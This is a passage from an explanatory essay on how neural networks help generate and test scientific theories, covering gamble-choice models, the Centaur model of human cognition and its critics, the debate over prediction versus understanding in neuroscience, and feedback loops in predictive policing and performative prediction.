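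Movva and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to text in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from texts, selected those that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model name them. In one application, they looked for what distinguishes Republicans' speeches in the US Congress from Democrats'. The language model does the naming that online participants did for the mug shots, but researchers still have to check each name against new texts.

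### Choosing between gambles

Faces contain so much detail that researchers had few ideas about what to look for. Psychologists and economists have the opposite problem with choices between simple gambles, for which *To each their own theory* cites a count of at least 65 competing theories.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between pairs of gambles with stated payouts and probabilities. Their data set covered 9,831 of these choice problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier one. They used networks to compare whole families of theories.

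The simplest theory is that people prefer the gamble with the higher average payout. Expected utility theory replaces each payout x with its value to the person, u(x). Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a weight, π(p), because people may treat a 1% chance as if it were larger:

value of a gamble = u(x₁)π(p₁) + u(x₂)π(p₂) + …

Suppose u(x) is the square root of x and the probabilities are left unweighted. Then a guaranteed £49 has a value of 7, while an even chance of £100 or nothing has a value of 5. A person who values money this way would prefer the £49, although the gamble pays £50 on average.

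Theorists have usually proposed a formula for each curve. Peterson and colleagues kept the equation but let small neural networks learn the curves from the data. Training thus searched for the best theory of a given form and produced two curves that anyone can plot and read. The researchers then relaxed the restrictions, ending with a network that could use all the information about both gambles in any way. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

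| Model | What it allows | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any curve for payouts | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Any curves for payouts and probabilities | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything about both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | A choice between two curves of each kind | 84.2% |

The unrestricted network gave little insight into why people choose as they do, but it showed that the older theories could be improved. Much of its advantage came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. In many of the problems where this mattered most, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, or the choice was between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

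This led them to the mixture of theories, which assumes that people use different strategies for different problems. It has two curves for payouts, one of which gives losses more weight than gains, and two for probabilities. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. Two more networks set the mix of curves for each problem, so part of the theory is still a network. The researchers could describe roughly what these networks respond to, such as the best and worst possible outcomes.

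The data were the shares of people who chose each gamble. In such data, a group whose members each stick to one strategy can look like one person who switches between strategies. When the researchers adjusted the mixture of theories to individual participants, it predicted their choices a little better than prospect theory did, with an average squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

A more serious doubt concerns the participants, who did the experiment online. Networks trained on their choices don't predict laboratory choices especially well, and a network trained on laboratory choices has about five times the error on online ones. Online participants were more evenly divided than laboratory participants even when one gamble was clearly better, probably because some were guessing. Adding guesses and random noise to the laboratory network's predictions accounts for more than half the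 difference. The mixture of theories has a special rule for gambles that are clearly better, so part of the apparent strategy that rule describes may be inattention.

The same approach has since worked for games in which each player's payoff depends on what the other does. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 such games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. They then built a readable model from the network, in which people's ability to reason about the other player depends on how complicated the game is.

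### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to use one network to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment. They described 160 psychology experiments in words, including more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. The resulting model, Centaur, is much less specialised than the earlier networks because the experiments cover memory, learning and decision-making.

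Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of its training data. They measured error as the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, added a third option to a task with two, or gave it logic problems of a kind not in the training data.

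Critics deny that this makes Centaur a theory of the mind. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) report that the model can recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people recall about seven. Psychologists who study memory want to explain this limit. If a model doesn't have it, the model's success on other tasks is poor evidence that it remembers as people do.

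Other tests suggest that Centaur sometimes gets the right answer without using the task instructions. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with one that said to always choose a particular option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It predicted those choices better when given the original instructions, so it wasn't ignoring them entirely.

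Namazova and colleagues (2025) found another weakness when they had Centaur take part in experiments by itself. In the original tests, it predicted each choice after reading the same person's real earlier choices. When it had only its own earlier choices to go on, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. A long record of someone's choices makes the next one easier to guess, whatever process produced them, much as a network can continue a planet's ellipse from a hundred past positions without calculating the gravitational force.

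These objections count against Centaur as a theory but much less against it as a research tool, and Binz and colleagues also used it as a tool. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. Asked to explain the choices, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule predicted choices less well than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers changed the rule so that people weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together. The new rule predicted choices about as well as Centaur, and anyone can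 understand it without knowing how Centaur works.

### Is there a trade-off in neuroscience?

Neuroscientists also use networks to predict the activity of brain cells, or to work out from that activity what a person or animal is doing. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that neuroscientists who do this give up some understanding to get better predictions. In her words, models of neural systems are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both".

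Her example is about how the brain controls the arm. In 1986, Georgopoulos and colleagues described a simple way to work out the direction of an arm movement from cells in the motor cortex. Each cell has a preferred direction, in which movements make it fire most. The method adds up arrows in the preferred directions, each as long as the increase in that cell's firing:

direction = (increase in cell 1) × **d**₁ + (increase in cell 2) × **d**₂ + …

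If a cell that prefers movements to the right fires 3 units more than usual, and one that prefers upward movements fires 4 units more, the arm is moving up and to the right, at about 53 degrees above the horizontal. This simplifies how the cells work, but it is easy to see how each one affects the answer. In 2012, Sussillo and colleagues did the same job more accurately with a neural network, but neuroscientists could no longer see how each part affected the answer. Chirimuuta thinks that writing out the network's equations wouldn't restore that understanding, because they would have too many terms, interacting in too many ways, for anybody to get a feel for what changing one of them would do.

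Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that complicated models are harder to understand. They deny that this makes them worse for understanding the brain, because a model that takes years to interpret may reveal more than one that takes a minute. They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists who study a system with five interacting parts. Bob's model is x₁ + x₂, and he can calculate it perfectly. Alice has a better model with five terms, but she leaves one out, so what she calculates is

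0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

She also makes arithmetic mistakes. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner conclude that she understands the system better, although she understands her model less well.

The example is too favorable because Alice's terms stand for the system's real parts, so whatever she learns about her model is also roughly true of the system. With a trained network, researchers usually don't know whether any of its parts correspond to parts of the brain. Crook and Kästner also count the ability to predict as one sign of understanding, along with the ability to answer a wide range of questions and to intervene. Someone who thinks understanding requires a correct explanation could reply that Alice has only become better at predicting.

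Still, they are right that Chirimuuta's conclusion doesn't follow from the difficulty of the equations. Neuroscientists rarely rely on one model. They can use an accurate network to find which patterns of activity matter and then explain those patterns with a simpler model, as the psychologists did with Centaur and the product ratings. A field can have both accurate predictions and understanding even if no single model provides both.

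### When the network is the theory

This reply is strongest when researchers use the network as an instrument. Once people had named grooming as a possible influence on judges, researchers could test this without the network. In Lawler and Sullivan's terms, the explanation would be model-induced.

Suppose instead that a neuroscientist proposes that the brain recognises objects in the same way as a particular network. The network's method is then the proposed explanation, so anyone who doesn't know that method knows only that the brain does whatever the network does. The network may predict the brain's behaviour very well, but how it works would still need explaining. In this case, understanding the phenomenon seems to require understanding the network, at least at the level at which the two are supposed to be alike. It wouldn't require knowing every weight, just as understanding a brain doesn't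 require knowing every cell.

Understanding the network's method would also not be enough, because the brain may use a different one. Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of cells in a monkey's visual system, and that networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting this activity. But when an object's shape and surface texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually go by the shape, while many networks go by the texture. Researchers found this difference by testing what the networks' answers depended on, and measuring how well the networks predict brain activity would not by itself have revealed it.

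How researchers build and train networks can also help explain the brain. If many networks develop the same property whenever they learn to recognise objects, the brain may have that property because it has to recognise objects too. Researchers choose the task, the architecture and the learning rule, so they can vary them one at a time.

Crook and Kästner describe a study of this kind on working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to remember items during a delay. In some networks, the connections could briefly change strength, as connections between brain cells do. Both kinds of network could remember the items despite distractions, but those with changeable connections worked better after the researchers removed some of the connections, and their activity was more like that in the front of a monkey's brain. This supports the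 idea that short-lived changes in connections help the brain remember.

The researchers could learn this without working out the whole trained network because they had built in the proposed mechanism, though they did have to understand that part. If they had trained one very large network on everything and found that it matched the monkey's brain, they would not have known whether the changeable connections had anything to do with the match.

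Centaur is closer to the very large network. A psychologist who proposed it as a theory of how people decide would have to find out how it predicts their decisions. That might be easier than studying people, since a researcher can record and alter every part of a network as often as they like. But the critics' tests suggest that Centaur sometimes succeeds in ways that people don't, so studying it might reveal more about Centaur than about people.

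### When people respond to the model

People, unlike planets, can respond to predictions about themselves. Institutions also act on predictions, and their actions affect the records that researchers use to train the next model. Judges' decisions had already shaped the data on rearrests, because only released defendants could be rearrested.

Police records can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records list 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. A model sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where officers record 10 new crimes each week, while nobody records any in the other district. After ten weeks, the totals are 111 and 10. Each week the model correctly predicted where the next crimes would be recorded, although the districts are equally dangerous. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al.,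 2018) showed mathematically that such a system can keep sending police to the same places regardless of the true crime rates.

As with the courts' reoffending scores, studying the model wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, a researcher has to know how the police collected the records, or send patrols to both districts for a while.

Predictions can also change behaviour directly. Imagine an app that forecasts how many drivers will use a road. If it forecast no traffic, 1,000 drivers would come, and every two cars it forecasts persuade one driver to go another way:

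actual drivers = 1,000 − 0.5 × forecast

If the app forecasts 1,000 drivers, only 500 come. If its makers then retrain it on that result, it forecasts 500, and 750 come. The next forecasts are 750 and 625, and they eventually settle at about 667, where the forecast is correct. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helped to produce no longer changes it. They proved that retraining leads to a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the forecasts. If the response is too strong, the forecasts may never settle. For example, if each forecast driver kept away 1.5 drivers instead of 0.5, a forecast of 1,000 would keep everyone away, the next forecast would be 0, and all 1,000 drivers would return.

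At 667 drivers, the app is accurate and its formula is simple, but the records no longer show that 1,000 drivers would want to use the road if there were no forecast. A researcher who didn't know that drivers had seen the forecasts would underestimate demand by a third.

Explaining a social phenomenon can change it too. After reading about the mug shot study, defence lawyers may tell their clients to shave before a hearing, and judges may try to ignore grooming. Grooming would then be a weaker predictor of who goes to jail. The original network would still describe how judges in one American county decided between 2017 and 2020, but researchers would need new records to find out how those judges decide now.
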